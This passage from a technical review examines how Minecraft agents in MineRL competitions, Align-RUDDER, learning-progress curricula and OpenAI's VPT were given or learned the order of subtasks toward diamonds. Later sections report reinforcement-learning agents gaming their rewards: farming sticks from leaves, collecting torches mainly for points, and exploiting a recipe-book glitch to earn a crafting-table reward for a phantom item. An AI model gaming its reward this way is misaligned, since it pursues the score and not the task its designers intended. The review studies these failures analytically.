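| 7. Diamond | 0% | 0% | reinforcement learning |

Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives iron ore in about 34% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in just under 4%. These rates imply an average score of over 100 points, which is closer to what the team measured during training than to the official score of 76.97. *JueWu-MC* attributes the lower official score to a change in the version of MineRL used for the evaluation.

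Both agents chose at random in the fourth stage and did about equally well there. JueWu-MC did better in the other stages, both at crafting the wooden and iron pickaxes and at finding and mining wood, stone and iron ore. The team had added three techniques. The first taught the network which part of the picture each action affects. The second gave the agent a small bonus for reaching situations like those in its own successful attempts. The third, used for crafting, kept only the recordings that followed the most common order of steps and trained ten policies on different portions of them. When the team tested the agent without each technique in turn, performance always fell, but it fell least without the bonus.

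The two agents had similar stages, similar schedulers and nearly the same rules, but the newer one scored almost twice as much, which is decent evidence that the learning algorithm mattered. The team never tested its techniques without the stages, so the experiment can't show how much the stages contributed.

In the first stage, the team gave the agent increasing rewards as it approached a state that earns a reward. This seems to conflict with the rules, since Kanervisto and colleagues write that the research track prohibited reward shaping. They also write that the organisers checked the code in both rounds, so the organisers presumably judged the winning entry acceptable.

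### Scripts and crafted actions in 2021

Agents in the intro track got the first diamonds in the competition's history. X3 also entered this track and came second with 442.38 points. Its agent used a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of hand-written rules that select the next action based on the situation. These rules handled every stage except chopping trees, which the agent learned through imitation and reinforcement learning.

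The team also wrote compound actions, such as attacking until the inventory changes or time runs out, and clearing a nearby vein of ore. The agent looked for particular colours on the screen to avoid dying and to identify certain blocks. It got an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and a diamond in 10%. Those rates would produce at least 485 points, so they probably weren't measured on exactly the same runs as the official score.

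X3 divided the work between scripts and learning as Kanervisto and colleagues would have recommended. To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent has to put down a crafting table, look at it and give the right command. It needs to do this only once per episode, so a learning agent gets little practice, but a programmer can write it as an if-then rule. Finding a tree and walking up to it is much harder to program, and learning worked better for that. Consistent with this, the best research-track agents often failed to make the wooden pickaxe, while the best intro-track agent did not.

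WinOrGoHome, the winner of the intro track, trained a single network for the whole task instead of dividing it into stages. It used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. The agent scored 645.55 points and got a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes.

The designers built their knowledge of the game into the actions, inputs and reward instead. They wrote 20 useful actions and blocked some of them when they made no sense in the game. They told the network how many of each item it was carrying and had collected so far. They also replaced the official reward with a more elaborate one meant to lead the agent through the dependencies among the items. Training took 2.5 billion frames, more than 300 times what the research track allowed.

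The table compares the main entries. Scores from different years or tracks are not directly comparable, because the rules differed.

| Entry | Who set the stages | What triggered a switch | Scripted or learned | Score | Diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDS, 2019 (as in ForgER) | a recorded game | having the listed quantity | learned policies, fixed sequence | 61.61 | none |
| SEIHAI, 2020 | the designers | a learned scheduler | three learned policies, two partly or wholly random | 39.55 | none |
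| JueWu-MC, 2021 research | official rewards and human timings | a learned scheduler | five learned policies, two random | 76.97 | none |
| X3, 2021 intro | the designers | hand-written rules | scripted except for trees | 442.38 | about 10% of runs |
| WinOrGoHome, 2021 intro | no stages | no switching | one learned policy, hand-designed actions and rewards | 645.55 | 21% of episodes |

### Did dividing the task help?

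Milani and colleagues report that six of the nine best teams in 2019 used hierarchical reinforcement learning, including the top four. Seven used the human recordings, and all nine reduced the set of actions.

Among the teams that placed without a hierarchy, UEFDRL trained a single network to imitate the recordings and came fifth with 17.90 points, while karolisram used PPO with no human data and came ninth with 7.87. Both agents' training still reflected the order of the items. UEFDRL's network imitated people who already knew the order, and karolisram's agent earned a reward at each step in that order.

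Hierarchical agents seem to have scored higher on average, but more than half of the gap depends on how one classifies two entries. Milani and colleagues count six hierarchical agents, but their descriptions of the entries identify only five. Those five averaged 36.7 points, while the other four averaged 12.3. *JueWu-MC* classifies the published methods of the second- and third-placed teams as end-to-end learning, meaning one policy for the whole task. Moving those two teams to the other group changes the averages to 33.4 and 22.1.

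UEFDRL is more closely comparable to the runner-up, mc_rl, since both learned only from recordings. Milani and colleagues describe mc_rl's policies as hierarchical, and it scored 42.41 to UEFDRL's 17.90. But the hierarchy may not explain even this difference, since according to *SEIHAI*, the runner-up's own paper emphasised network design, the training objective and how the team varied its data.

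The later competitions are no clearer about whether dividing the task into stages helps. In 2020 the hierarchical SEIHAI came first, but two teams that used plain imitation scored 13.29 and 12.79, well ahead of two hierarchical agents with 5.16 and 2.49. In the 2021 research track, the hierarchical JueWu-MC beat WinOrGoHome's single imitation policy by 76.97 to 22.97. In the intro track the same two teams finished in the opposite order, and WinOrGoHome won with an agent that had no stages.

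JBR_HSE, a research-track team, tried a hierarchy that ignored the items. It cut every recorded game into segments of equal duration, trained a policy on each segment and used another network to choose among the policies. It scored 10.33. The team blamed this mainly on having too little training left for the choosing network, though the result might also mean that stages help only when they match the tech tree.

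These contests did not isolate the effect of hierarchy, because the teams also differed in their networks, actions, use of human data and skill. Strong teams may have been more likely to attempt complicated agents. The scores are also noisy. Over 100 episodes, the average rises by 4.5 points if a single episode that would have ended with stone tools and a furnace instead reaches an iron pickaxe. CDS scored 29.62 in the first round of 2019 and 61.61 in the second.

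The official baselines are a poor substitute for a controlled test. *JueWu-MC* cites their scores, all below 3, as a sign that learning the whole task with one policy is very hard, but WinOrGoHome's single-policy imitation agent scored 22.97 under the same limits. Part of its improvement over an earlier entry came from giving the network its current reward as an input, so the agent still used the official list to track which stage it had reached.

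Stages probably helped when practice was scarce. With eight million frames, an agent that must relearn the early steps before it can attempt the later ones gets very little experience with iron. Separate policies let a team train each skill on the matching part of the human recordings. With 2.5 billion frames, hand-designed actions and a detailed reward, WinOrGoHome's agent could manage without stages, though it still had the item list in the form of rewards.

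### Is it fair to set the subtasks by hand?

The case for using the order of the items is that it is real and known. Anyone who wants a diamond has to make a stone pickaxe before an iron one, and an engineer with the same kind of knowledge about a factory or a robot would use it. *SEIHAI* argues that combining human knowledge with efficient learning is a competitive way to solve long tasks whose structure is explicit. The organisers supplied recordings with labelled subtasks and graphs of the order in which players collected items, and they presented Minecraft's hierarchy as one of its attractions for research.

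Kanervisto and colleagues add that allowing scripts makes comparisons fairer. If a short rule crafts a pickaxe more reliably than a trained network, a competition that bans such rules won't show this in its results. They therefore recommend an unrestricted track alongside the main one, though they consider its high-scoring entries less interesting academically.

However, the competition's purpose was not to obtain diamonds. The 2019 proposal discourages hand-engineered features specific to Minecraft because they "do not demonstrate fundamental algorithmic improvements". When designers give an agent its stages, its success shows that it can learn each stage but is no evidence that it could have found the stages itself. The disguise introduced in 2020 did not solve this problem. Guss and colleagues concede in their retrospective that entrants' knowledge of Minecraft still shaped their algorithms,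 for example in their decision to use a hierarchy at all.

To help settle the matter, they propose running each team's training code on a different game, with the actions and observations disguised in the same way. SEIHAI's five stages would probably fail, since a tree-chopping stage is useless in a game without trees. ForgER's and JueWu-MC's procedures for finding stages might still work, which is an advantage over a list written by hand. But both procedures require someone else to know the order first, because JueWu-MC's needs a game that already rewards the intermediate steps and ForgER's needs recordings of people who know what to collect.

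## Can the order of subtasks be learned from demonstrations or from progress?

A designer who writes an item list decides which items count, what order they go in, and how to detect success, usually with a program that checks the agent's inventory for a new item. An agent might learn one of these and still depend on the designer for the others.

Two research groups tried to learn the order of subtasks instead of having a designer specify it. Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues (2020), in *Align-RUDDER*, extracted the order from recordings of human players. Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI used the agent's success rates, rather than recordings, to determine what it practised next.

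### Finding the steps that successful players share

Patil and colleagues gave their agent a diamond-only reward. They observed that in a task like ObtainDiamond, the return a good player can expect stays flat for long stretches and jumps when the player completes a step, such as making an iron pickaxe. If a program can find the jumps, it can give the agent part of the diamond's reward at each one. An earlier method, RUDDER, trained a neural network to find them, but training the network takes many examples of success.

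Align-RUDDER finds subtasks in players' demonstrations by using *sequence alignment*, which biologists use to compare proteins. An alignment program writes several sequences one below the other and inserts gaps so that matching parts line up. If one player picks up dirt between collecting a log and making planks, and another doesn't, the program puts a gap opposite the dirt. Events that many successful players share probably matter to getting a diamond, just as parts of a protein that many species share probably matter to its function.

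In Minecraft, the method has five steps:

1. **Define events.** A program compares each moment of a recording with the next and groups similar changes in the image and inventory. The researchers removed the very large groups and merged small ones, which left 19 kinds of event, all of them inventory changes. Each recording then becomes a string of letters, one per event.
2. **Score the matches.** Lining up two events of the same kind scores 1/*p*, where *p* is that event's share of all events in the recordings. An event that makes up 20% of the total scores 5, and one that makes up 1% scores 100. Lining up two different events costs a small penalty.
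3. **Align the recordings.** The researchers took the ten shortest recordings that ended with a diamond and aligned them with ClustalW, a standard program from biology.
4. **Build a profile.** The profile records how often each event occurs at each position in the alignment.
5. **Move the reward.** As the agent plays, the program aligns its events so far with the profile and pays a reward whenever the match improves.

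The reward at each step is

R = C × (S(now) − S(one step earlier))

where S is the alignment score of the episode so far, and C is a constant that scales the rewards to the size of the original one. A correction at the end of the episode makes the total equal to the original return. An episode without a diamond therefore adds up to zero, however far the agent got. MineRL's milestone rewards lack this repayment. With it, a bad alignment may fail to speed up learning, but it doesn't change which policies are best.

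That guarantee covers an agent that maximises the whole redistributed return. In Minecraft, Patil and colleagues also used the rewards to divide the task. They treated every position in the profile with a high enough average reward as a subgoal, which gave 31 subtasks. There are only 19 kinds of event, so some must repeat, and the learned list therefore includes some information about quantities. Each subtask had its own policy, which first imitated the recordings and then practised in the game for 50,000 to 500,000 steps. These policies earned rewards for reaching their own subgoals, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply to them.

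### One diamond in a thousand episodes

The agent got a diamond in 0.1% of episodes. This is low, but the agent had to complete 31 subtasks in a row, so its average success rate on each was about 80%. With a 50% success rate on each subtask, it would have got a diamond about once in two billion episodes.

Patil and colleagues trained Align-RUDDER within the competition's limit of eight million steps and without its milestone rewards, though they did not enter the contest. They compare it with ForgER++, the agent with a hand-adjusted item list, and report that ForgER++ obtained a diamond in 0.0667% of episodes. Skrynnik and colleagues' table shows one diamond in 1,000 episodes for ForgER++, or 0.1%, the same rate as Align-RUDDER's. Both agents found too few diamonds to tell which was better.

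The paper's description of the agent as learning from "only ten demonstrations" is true only of the order of subtasks. The subtask policies imitated segments from all the available recordings, including those for chopping trees and making an iron pickaxe. There are 117 ObtainDiamond recordings alone, and 67 of them end with a diamond.

The designers also set several parts of the agent by hand:

- They decided which groups of events to merge or discard. The method works best with about 20 kinds of event, because with many more, the program can't distinguish a good alignment from a chance one.
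- They chose the threshold that turns a rewarded event into a subgoal.
- They gave the agent separate commands for crafting, placing, equipping and smelting particular items, such as "planks" or "furnace". This is abstract crafting, and the menu of commands is itself a short list of useful items.
- They drew the agent's inventory, which had room for 18 kinds of item, onto the game image as a row of shaded squares.
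- They replayed recorded successes on the early subtasks so that the later policies could start practising from there. Otherwise a policy for mining iron would have had to wait for every earlier policy to succeed.

The best evidence for alignment comes from simpler tests. In one, the agent had to fetch a key and open a chest, and the researchers checked whether each method gave extra reward to these two events. After training on two to ten episodes, alignment did so 96% of the time and RUDDER's network 46%. In two grid worlds divided into rooms, Align-RUDDER learned significantly faster than the other methods when given ten or fewer demonstrations. With 50 or 100, it had no significant advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning that began by imitating the demonstrations. Patil and colleagues did not run their Minecraft agent with a hand-written list, so we can't tell from its diamond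 rate how good the learned list was.

### Practising whatever is changing

In a task they called "Simon Says", Kanitscheider and colleagues asked their agent for one Minecraft item at a time from a list of 107. The agent had five minutes to get the item and earned one point if it did. It then received a new request in the same world. The episode ended after 30 minutes, or earlier if the agent died or failed twice in a row.

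An agent that practises items at random wastes most of its time. Suppose that 107 items form a chain in which each is learnable only after the one before. At any moment, only one of them is worth practising, because the agent has already mastered the earlier items and has no chance at the later ones. The designers measured *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate on each item, instead of writing out the order themselves.

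To do this, a program keeps a running average of the agent's successes on each item and smooths it again to get a second average that responds more slowly. When the agent improves, the fast average rises above the slow one. When its success rate settles, the two averages meet. Learning progress is the gap between them, after an adjustment that gives more weight to items the agent seldom obtains:

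progress = |f(fast) − f(slow)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1)

With this adjustment, an increase in success rate from 10% to 20% counts about eight times as much as one from 60% to 70%. The program then devotes about 90% of practice to the roughly one-fifth of items that show the most progress. As the agent masters an item, its progress on that item falls to zero and practice shifts to others. By then the agent obtains the mastered item more often, so it has more chances to discover by accident what that item makes possible.

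A simpler rule would be to practise items with a middling success rate, but a middling rate doesn't always mean that there is more to learn. An agent can make jungle planks only if it starts near a jungle. If this happens 20% of the time, even a perfect agent succeeds in only 20% of attempts. The simpler rule might keep choosing jungle planks forever, even though learning progress would drop to zero once the agent stopped improving.

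The vertical bars in the formula make a falling success rate count as progress too. Without them, an agent that was getting better at collecting saplings spent more time on the surface, improved at other surface items, and forgot how to mine. The program did not respond to the decline, and the agent took 1,000 to 2,000 training updates to start recovering its underground skills. With the bars, the program sent the agent back to practise mining as soon as its success rate at mining dropped.

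*Teacher-Student Curriculum Learning* (2017) had already described a way to choose tasks automatically. Its automatic curriculum for five Minecraft mazes did about as well as a hand-made order, while an agent that practised only the hardest maze made no progress. There, too, the program chose when to practise each task, but the designers supplied the tasks.

### How much the exploration bonus contributed

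Kanitscheider and colleagues also rewarded the agent for obtaining items it hadn't been asked for. The *N*th copy of an item earned a bonus proportional to 0.5ᴺ, but only if the agent then held more copies than at any earlier point in the episode, so it couldn't collect bonuses by dropping an item and picking it up again.

With this bonus, an agent asked for a difficult item could get more reward by gathering easy items it already knew how to get. The researchers therefore tried a second version, which rewarded only items that the agent obtained in fewer than 10% of requests. The table shows how many items the agent learned under each arrangement, counting an item as learned if the success rate was above 5%.

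| How the agent trained | Items learned, out of 107 |
|---|---|
| Items requested at random, no bonus | 17 |
| Items requested at random, bonus for every item | 43 |
| Items requested at random, bonus only for items not yet learned | about 70 |
| Items requested by learning progress, bonus only for items not yet learned | 82 |

The exploration bonus is in effect a milestone reward for all 107 items, and it accounts for most of the improvement. Of the 65 items that separate the first row from the last, the two versions of the bonus added about 53 and the choice of requests about 12. But the narrower bonus also depends on the agent's success rates, so a fair estimate of the gain from everything learned from progress is 39 items. These figures come from one run of each arrangement, because a run took 21 days on 32 graphics processors. The researchers report that results varied little between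 runs, and they published the project as "partial work" without further comparisons.

The best agent learned to obtain every surface and stone item, most iron items, half the gold items and "a few diamond items". Its success rates aren't comparable with those on ObtainDiamond, because it might already have been carrying an iron pickaxe when asked for a diamond. It kept its inventory from one request to the next, and half of new episodes began with the inventory from the end of the previous one.

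The controls were also easier than a human player's. An action called "channel attack" held down the attack button for a fixed time that depended on the tool in the agent's hand, so one decision could replace the 60 consecutive presses that a log takes in the native interface. The agent crafted items with single commands, and the program disabled any command that wouldn't work at that moment, so an agent without iron never wasted time trying to craft an iron pickaxe. The disabled commands revealed part of the recipes, but not what to collect next.

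### What each group still had to supply

| | Align-RUDDER | Learning-progress curriculum |
|---|---|---|
| Which items count | learned from recordings, among 18 kinds in the inventory | supplied as a list of 107 |
| Their order | learned from ten recordings of people who got a diamond | learned from changes in the agent's success rates |
| How to detect success | partly learned, by matching inventory changes to known events | supplied, by checking the inventory for the requested item |

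The curriculum is the more convincing example of learning an order because the agent had no human play to copy, so in principle it could find an order that nobody knew. Align-RUDDER learned its order from people who already knew it, so the method wouldn't help in a game that nobody had mastered.

Align-RUDDER has the advantage in choosing items. Kanitscheider and colleagues' list is less specific than the usual twelve because it includes signs, ladders and saplings, which an agent doesn't need to get a diamond. But it also includes the necessary steps, and leaving one out would probably have made the next much harder to find.

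Both methods also relied on an inventory that a program could read directly. This made success easy to detect in Minecraft, where most steps toward a diamond leave a new item in the inventory. Success would be harder to detect in a task such as building a shelter.

### Later attempts to discover subgoals

A later paper, *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), looks for subtasks in video without reading the inventory. It uses a network that predicts a player's next action. The predictions are fairly accurate while the player continues with one activity, such as chopping a tree. When the player switches to another activity, the prediction error jumps, and the program cuts the video there.

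Deng and colleagues retrained two existing agents on the resulting clips. Average performance on short tasks rose by 63.7% for one agent and 52.1% for the other, and on long tasks by 11.3% and 20.8%. Crafting causes no sudden change in mouse movement, so the researchers could also use the game's event logs to mark it. The method finds where one activity ends and another begins, but a separate planner still decides which activity should come next.

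Learning the order as well as the subtasks is much harder. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) used 500 recordings of an AI agent that played until it had two blocks of stone, about halfway down the twelve-item list. The researchers' program grouped similar-looking stretches of video into skills, then searched for sequences of skills that recurred. They gave it only the maximum number of skills.

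The discovered skills overlapped with the true ones by 31% with 44 skills, and by 38% when the researchers combined these into 14. Two older methods reached 14% and 6%, even though the researchers had given them the players' actions and the correct order. But the program found a different hierarchy in each of the 500 recordings. It treats two sequences as different if they differ in a single skill, so small labelling errors hid the pattern. An agent that used the discovered skills and hierarchy collected a log in half its attempts, while agents that used the true labels collected one in every attempt.

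Other researchers have let agents work out the tech tree by experiment. In *ADAM*, Yu and Lu (2024) had an agent take an action with a set of items, then remove one and try again. If the agent can still make planks without a crafting table, planks don't require one. A language model proposed the likely requirements, and the experiments ruled out the wrong ones. The resulting tech tree was almost perfect, and the agent still got diamonds after the researchers changed the recipes.

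Yu and Lu supplied ready-made actions, such as gathering a log, but hid their names. The agent could start with any items it had already discovered, which a normal player can't do. New actions became available only after the agent had obtained certain items, so the list of available actions revealed part of the order of subtasks.

*Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) dropped the chosen starting items. Its agent, XENON, starts with a language model's predictions of what each item requires. When it obtains an item, it replaces the prediction with the materials it used. If mining, crafting and smelting all fail repeatedly, it treats the prediction as wrong and tries the requirements of similar items.

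After 400 episodes in MineRL, XENON had learned the correct requirements for about 60% of 67 items. With more reliable hand-written controls in place of a learned controller, it reached about 90%. When the researchers then asked it for diamonds or items made with them, it succeeded in 64% of attempts using the requirements it had learned and 75% using the true ones. For items made with redstone, another underground mineral, the success rates were 0% and 75%, because XENON had failed to learn the requirements for those items.

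The diamond result is weaker evidence for a learned order than it appears, because Lee and colleagues gave XENON human-written plans for three goals at the start, including mining a diamond.

Researchers still commonly write the order of subtasks by hand. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) describes a planner that works backwards from the diamond through the recipes and picks the first item the agent lacks. The planner also includes hand-written advice about quantities, such as stocking up on wood before going underground and mining enough stone for both a furnace and a pickaxe.

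## What item rewards did VPT need on top of video pretraining?

In 2022, OpenAI's VPT project trained agents to imitate about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos. Most people who post such videos already know the tech tree, so an agent that imitated enough of them might learn the order of the items without anyone writing it down. Imitation alone got the agents as far as a crafting table or, with some extra recordings, stone tools. To get from there to diamonds, the designers rewarded the agent for fifteen kinds of item, in quantities they worked out from the recipes.

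### Learning to play from unlabelled video

Behavioural cloning needs a record of the player's actions, but a video shows only the results of those actions. Baker and colleagues therefore paid contractors $20 an hour to play while a program recorded their keypresses and mouse movements. They used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an *inverse dynamics model*, a network that infers the player's action at each moment of a clip. For example, if the view swings left between two frames, the player moved the mouse left.

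This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the network can also use the footage that follows each action. It got 90.6% of keypresses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Later tests suggested that about 100 hours of recordings, costing $2,000, would have worked nearly as well.

The researchers then searched the web for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" and found about 270,000 hours of video. They kept only footage from survival mode, in which players must gather or craft everything they use, and dropped clips with channel logos or the player's face on screen. That left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model labelled every frame with an action, and the researchers trained a second network, the *foundation model*, to predict each action from the frames before it. It had half a billion parameters, and training took nine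 days on 720 GPUs.

### How far imitation got without rewards

The foundation model learned to cut down trees, turn the logs into planks and make a crafting table through the native interface. It made an average of 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. It also learned to swim, hunt animals and eat what it caught, but it didn't get past the crafting table in the tech tree.

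Baker and colleagues tried to improve on this by training the model further on two narrower sets of recordings. For the *early-game model*, they chose web videos with descriptions such as "episode 1" or "from scratch" and used the first five minutes of each, about 3,000 hours in all. This model made 2.5 times as many crafting tables and 6.1 times as many planks as before, but it didn't make any new types of item.

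For the house-building model, VPT used 420 hours of play from contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house in a new world. Many of the contractors spent the first two minutes making a wooden pickaxe and then stone tools, and the model learned to do the same. It also made 213 times as many crafting tables as the foundation model. That would be about 40 an hour, seven times the contractors' rate, so a high count here doesn't mean the model plays well.

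| Model | What it imitated | Furthest item without rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 70,000 hours of web video | crafting table |
| Early-game | the same, then 3,000 hours of players starting new worlds | crafting table |
| House-building | the same as the foundation model, then 420 hours of contractors building houses | stone tools |

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) later tested two of VPT's cloned policies, which made no wooden pickaxes in 1,000 episodes.

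None of the three models reached iron smelting, although many players do it in the web videos. A cloned policy does what a typical player might do next, which is often building, farming or looking around. Even if the model has learned every step towards a diamond, imitation doesn't specifically train it to take them one after another.

### A reward for fifteen kinds of item

For the last stage, Baker and colleagues used reinforcement learning and gave the agent the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. OpenAI said in its announcement that the agent earned a reward for each item in the sequence leading to the pickaxe "to make this task tractable".

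VPT rewarded the agent for collecting a diamond pickaxe and the items needed to get one. Its designers chose these items by working backwards through the tech tree. A diamond pickaxe takes three diamonds and two sticks, mining the diamonds takes an iron pickaxe, and so on back to logs. The designers estimated how many of each item a person would gather along the way and rewarded the agent up to that number.

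The rewards also covered items that are useful to a player but not strictly necessary, such as coal and torches. Coal serves as fuel and is used to make torches, which light up a mine and keep monsters from appearing. According to the paper, everything on the list takes five logs, but the agent could earn rewards for eight, in case it ran out of wood or fuel.

The designers sorted the items into four tiers by base reward: 1 for wooden and stone items, 2 for items involving coal, 4 for those involving iron, and 8 for those involving diamond. They divided each base reward by the number of copies the agent was supposed to collect. Otherwise twenty planks would have been worth twenty times as much as a crafting table, and the agent might have kept making planks instead of using them.

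| Item | Number rewarded | Reward for each | Total for the item | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 | 2 |
| Stick | 16 | 1/16 | 1 | 3 |
| Crafting table | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 | 6 |
| Stone pickaxe | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Furnace | 1 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 | 10 |
| Torch | 16 | 1/8 | 2 | 12 |
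| Iron ore | 3 | 4/3 | 4 | 16 |
| Iron ingot | 3 | 4/3 | 4 | 20 |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| Diamond | no limit | 8/3 | 8 for the first three | 32 |
| Diamond pickaxe | no limit | 8 | 8 for the first | 40 |

Diamonds and diamond pickaxes have no limit because the designers wanted the agent to carry on after its first success.

This list contains more information than MineRL's, which has only eleven one-time rewards before the diamond. VPT's agent could earn rewards for up to 87 items before its first diamond, and the quantity rewarded for each item was a rough guide to how much to collect. For instance, it was rewarded for up to eleven cobblestones, exactly enough for a stone pickaxe and a furnace.

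The first diamond adds only 2.67 points to the 24 that an agent can collect on the way to it. That is 10% of the total at that stage, compared with 65% under MineRL's reward values.

### Keeping the agent close to human play

Reinforcement learning can erase skills that an agent learned in pretraining. While the agent is learning to collect logs, it doesn't use what it knows about furnaces, and thousands of small changes to the network can erase that knowledge before the agent has any iron ore to smelt.

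To prevent this, Baker and colleagues added a penalty for drifting away from the pretrained policy:

penalty = ρ × KL(pretrained policy, current policy)

KL is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is zero when both policies give every action the same probability. The coefficient ρ sets the strength of the penalty. It started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, which would leave it at about 0.03. The agent therefore became freer to depart from human habits as training went on.

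The penalty replaced a common bonus that encourages an agent to explore by rewarding unpredictable actions. When VPT's agent had no reason to prefer one action to another, the penalty pushed it to act as a person might, which is much more likely to lead to progress than pressing keys at random.

### The four runs

Each run used a smaller network, with 248 million parameters. The researchers collected about 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or 27 years of play. That is 16.8 billion frames, about 2,100 times the limit in MineRL's research track. An agent that died mid-episode lost everything it was carrying but could start again in the same world.

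The runs differed in the policy the agent started from and in whether it paid the penalty.

| Starting policy | Penalty for drifting | Average return | Furthest item learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | no | close to 0 | an occasional stick |
| Foundation model | yes | about 13 | iron ore and furnace |
| Early-game model | no | about 4 at most, judging by its items | crafting table |
| Early-game model | yes | about 25 | diamond pickaxe |

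**Random start.** This agent had the same item rewards as the others, with a bonus for unpredictable actions in place of the penalty. The only reward it found regularly was for sticks, which sometimes drop when a player breaks leaves. Breaking leaves is easier than cutting down a tree, but it yields sticks slowly and skips the logs and planks the agent needs for everything else. All sixteen sticks together are worth one point. The designers rewarded sticks because people make them from planks on the way to a pickaxe, but this agent could collect the reward without getting closer to a pickaxe.

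The return of 13 for the agent trained from the foundation model is consistent with what Baker and colleagues report about it. The wooden and stone items are worth 8 points and the iron ore 4, and a little coal would make up the rest. The agent never learned to smelt an ingot. The researchers think the foundation model was so unlikely to use a furnace correctly, even with the ore and fuel in its inventory, that the agent rarely received the reward for smelting.

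Without the penalty, the early-game model stopped progressing after 100,000 episodes. The agent had learned to obtain logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables reliably, but the early-game model could already make these four items, and the agent never learned to obtain a fifth. The researchers tried five learning rates for this run and kept the best. At the rate they used for the other runs, the agent didn't even learn to collect logs.

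Researchers have since seen the same problem in other environments. According to *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), agents often lose the skills they will need later in a task while learning its beginning. Methods that protect those skills doubled the best previous score for a neural network on NetHack, a difficult dungeon game.

The early-game model with the penalty was the agent that made diamond pickaxes. Here are its success rates beside those of contractors who had the same goal.

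| Item | Agent | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The contractors played for 20 minutes, but the human percentages apparently cover only the first ten, the length of the agent's episodes. The agent did better than people at every step up to the first diamond and much worse after it. It made a diamond pickaxe in about one in eight of the episodes where it found a diamond, while people did so in four out of five.

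### What a return of 25 means

The agent averaged 25 points, although it failed to make the iron pickaxe in up to a fifth of episodes. Collecting every item in full through the iron pickaxe earns 24 points. Even if the agent always collected every earlier item in full, it would average only about 23 points before counting diamonds or diamond pickaxes. Diamond pickaxes add 0.2. The remaining 1.6 points or so must come from diamonds, which requires about three in each episode in which the agent found any.

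This is barely possible, and only if the agent also earned nearly all the points for coal and torches. Without those 4 points, it would have needed about ten diamonds in each successful episode. Baker and colleagues saw that the agent rarely placed its torches or used coal as fuel for smelting. It seems to have collected coal and made torches mainly because they earned points, which suggests that a shorter list of rewarded items might have worked as well.

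*Interpretability in Action* (Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues, 2024) found that the published version of the agent cuts four logs at the start of an episode and moves on, although the designers had set rewards for four more, worth half a point in total.

### One run of each

Baker and colleagues trained each agent once because each run took six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs. They argue that deep learning results usually vary little between runs.

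A single run is probably enough for the random start, because a different random seed wouldn't much improve the agent's odds of holding down the attack button long enough to get a log. The difference between 13 and 25 is less certain. It depends largely on whether an agent discovered how to smelt iron, and a discovery that rare can happen in one run and not in the next.

In preliminary runs, the researchers compared the early-game and house-building models as starting points for reinforcement learning. The house-building model could already make stone tools, and it was still earning more reward at 500,000 episodes. After 800,000 episodes the early-game model overtook it and showed signs of smelting iron, so the researchers chose the early-game model for the main experiment. In this one comparison, the model that got further by imitation was the worse starting point for reinforcement learning.

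### Sparse and sometimes deceptive rewards

Even with 87 rewarded items before the first diamond, Baker and colleagues describe the reward as sparse because it comes so rarely. People often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe, with no listed reward in between. VPT used a discount factor of 0.999, which reduces the reward for a diamond 10,000 steps away to about 0.005% of its full value. During this search, the longest in the task, the agent has little to guide it except the habits it learned from people and what it learned from diamonds it found sooner.

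The researchers also call parts of the reward *deceptive*, meaning that the quickest way to earn one reward can make the next one harder to get. For example, after the agent makes a wooden pickaxe at its crafting table, the quickest way to get cobblestone is to dig straight down. But this leaves the table on the surface, and the agent will need a table again to make the stone pickaxe. A good player takes a few seconds to pick up the table first, but an agent that has only learned about the reward for cobblestone treats this as wasted time.

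Human data helps here because people in the videos tend to take their crafting tables with them or go back for them. The final agent learned to return to tables it had placed earlier.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about AI systems doing things their designers hadn't expected, describes another problem with VPT's rewards. Minecraft has a recipe book, a menu where the player clicks on an item to lay out its ingredients in the grid. If the player closes the inventory after clicking but before the ingredients appear, the item can show up in the inventory even though the player never made it. The phantom item can't be used, but VPT's reward program counted it as real.

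According to this account, the agent that started from the foundation model learned to collect the crafting table reward in this way, which left it with no table to put down and so no way to make a wooden pickaxe. The agent that started from the early-game model avoided this problem. The researchers suspect that it was more likely to make real tables because it had seen so many players do so, and that the trick was no longer worth using once the agent was regularly earning the larger rewards that follow.

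This story is hard to reconcile with the 2022 paper, even though Jeff Clune worked on both. In the paper, the run from the foundation model got as far as iron ore, which doesn't come from a crafting menu, and the agent's return of 13 is far more than the 4 points for everything up to a crafting table. The story may be about a different run, or an early part of the same one. If the glitch did hold the agent back, part of the gap between 13 and 25 comes from a bug in how the program detected success, and the gap is weaker evidence of how much training on the early-game videos helped.

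### A fixed routine

Reinforcement learning turned VPT from a model that imitated many kinds of play into one that pursues diamonds. *GROOT* (2023), a paper on a later Minecraft agent, compares that agent with several versions of VPT and reports that the version trained with item rewards had lost most of its abilities outside the route to diamonds. It began by looking for trees wherever it was placed.

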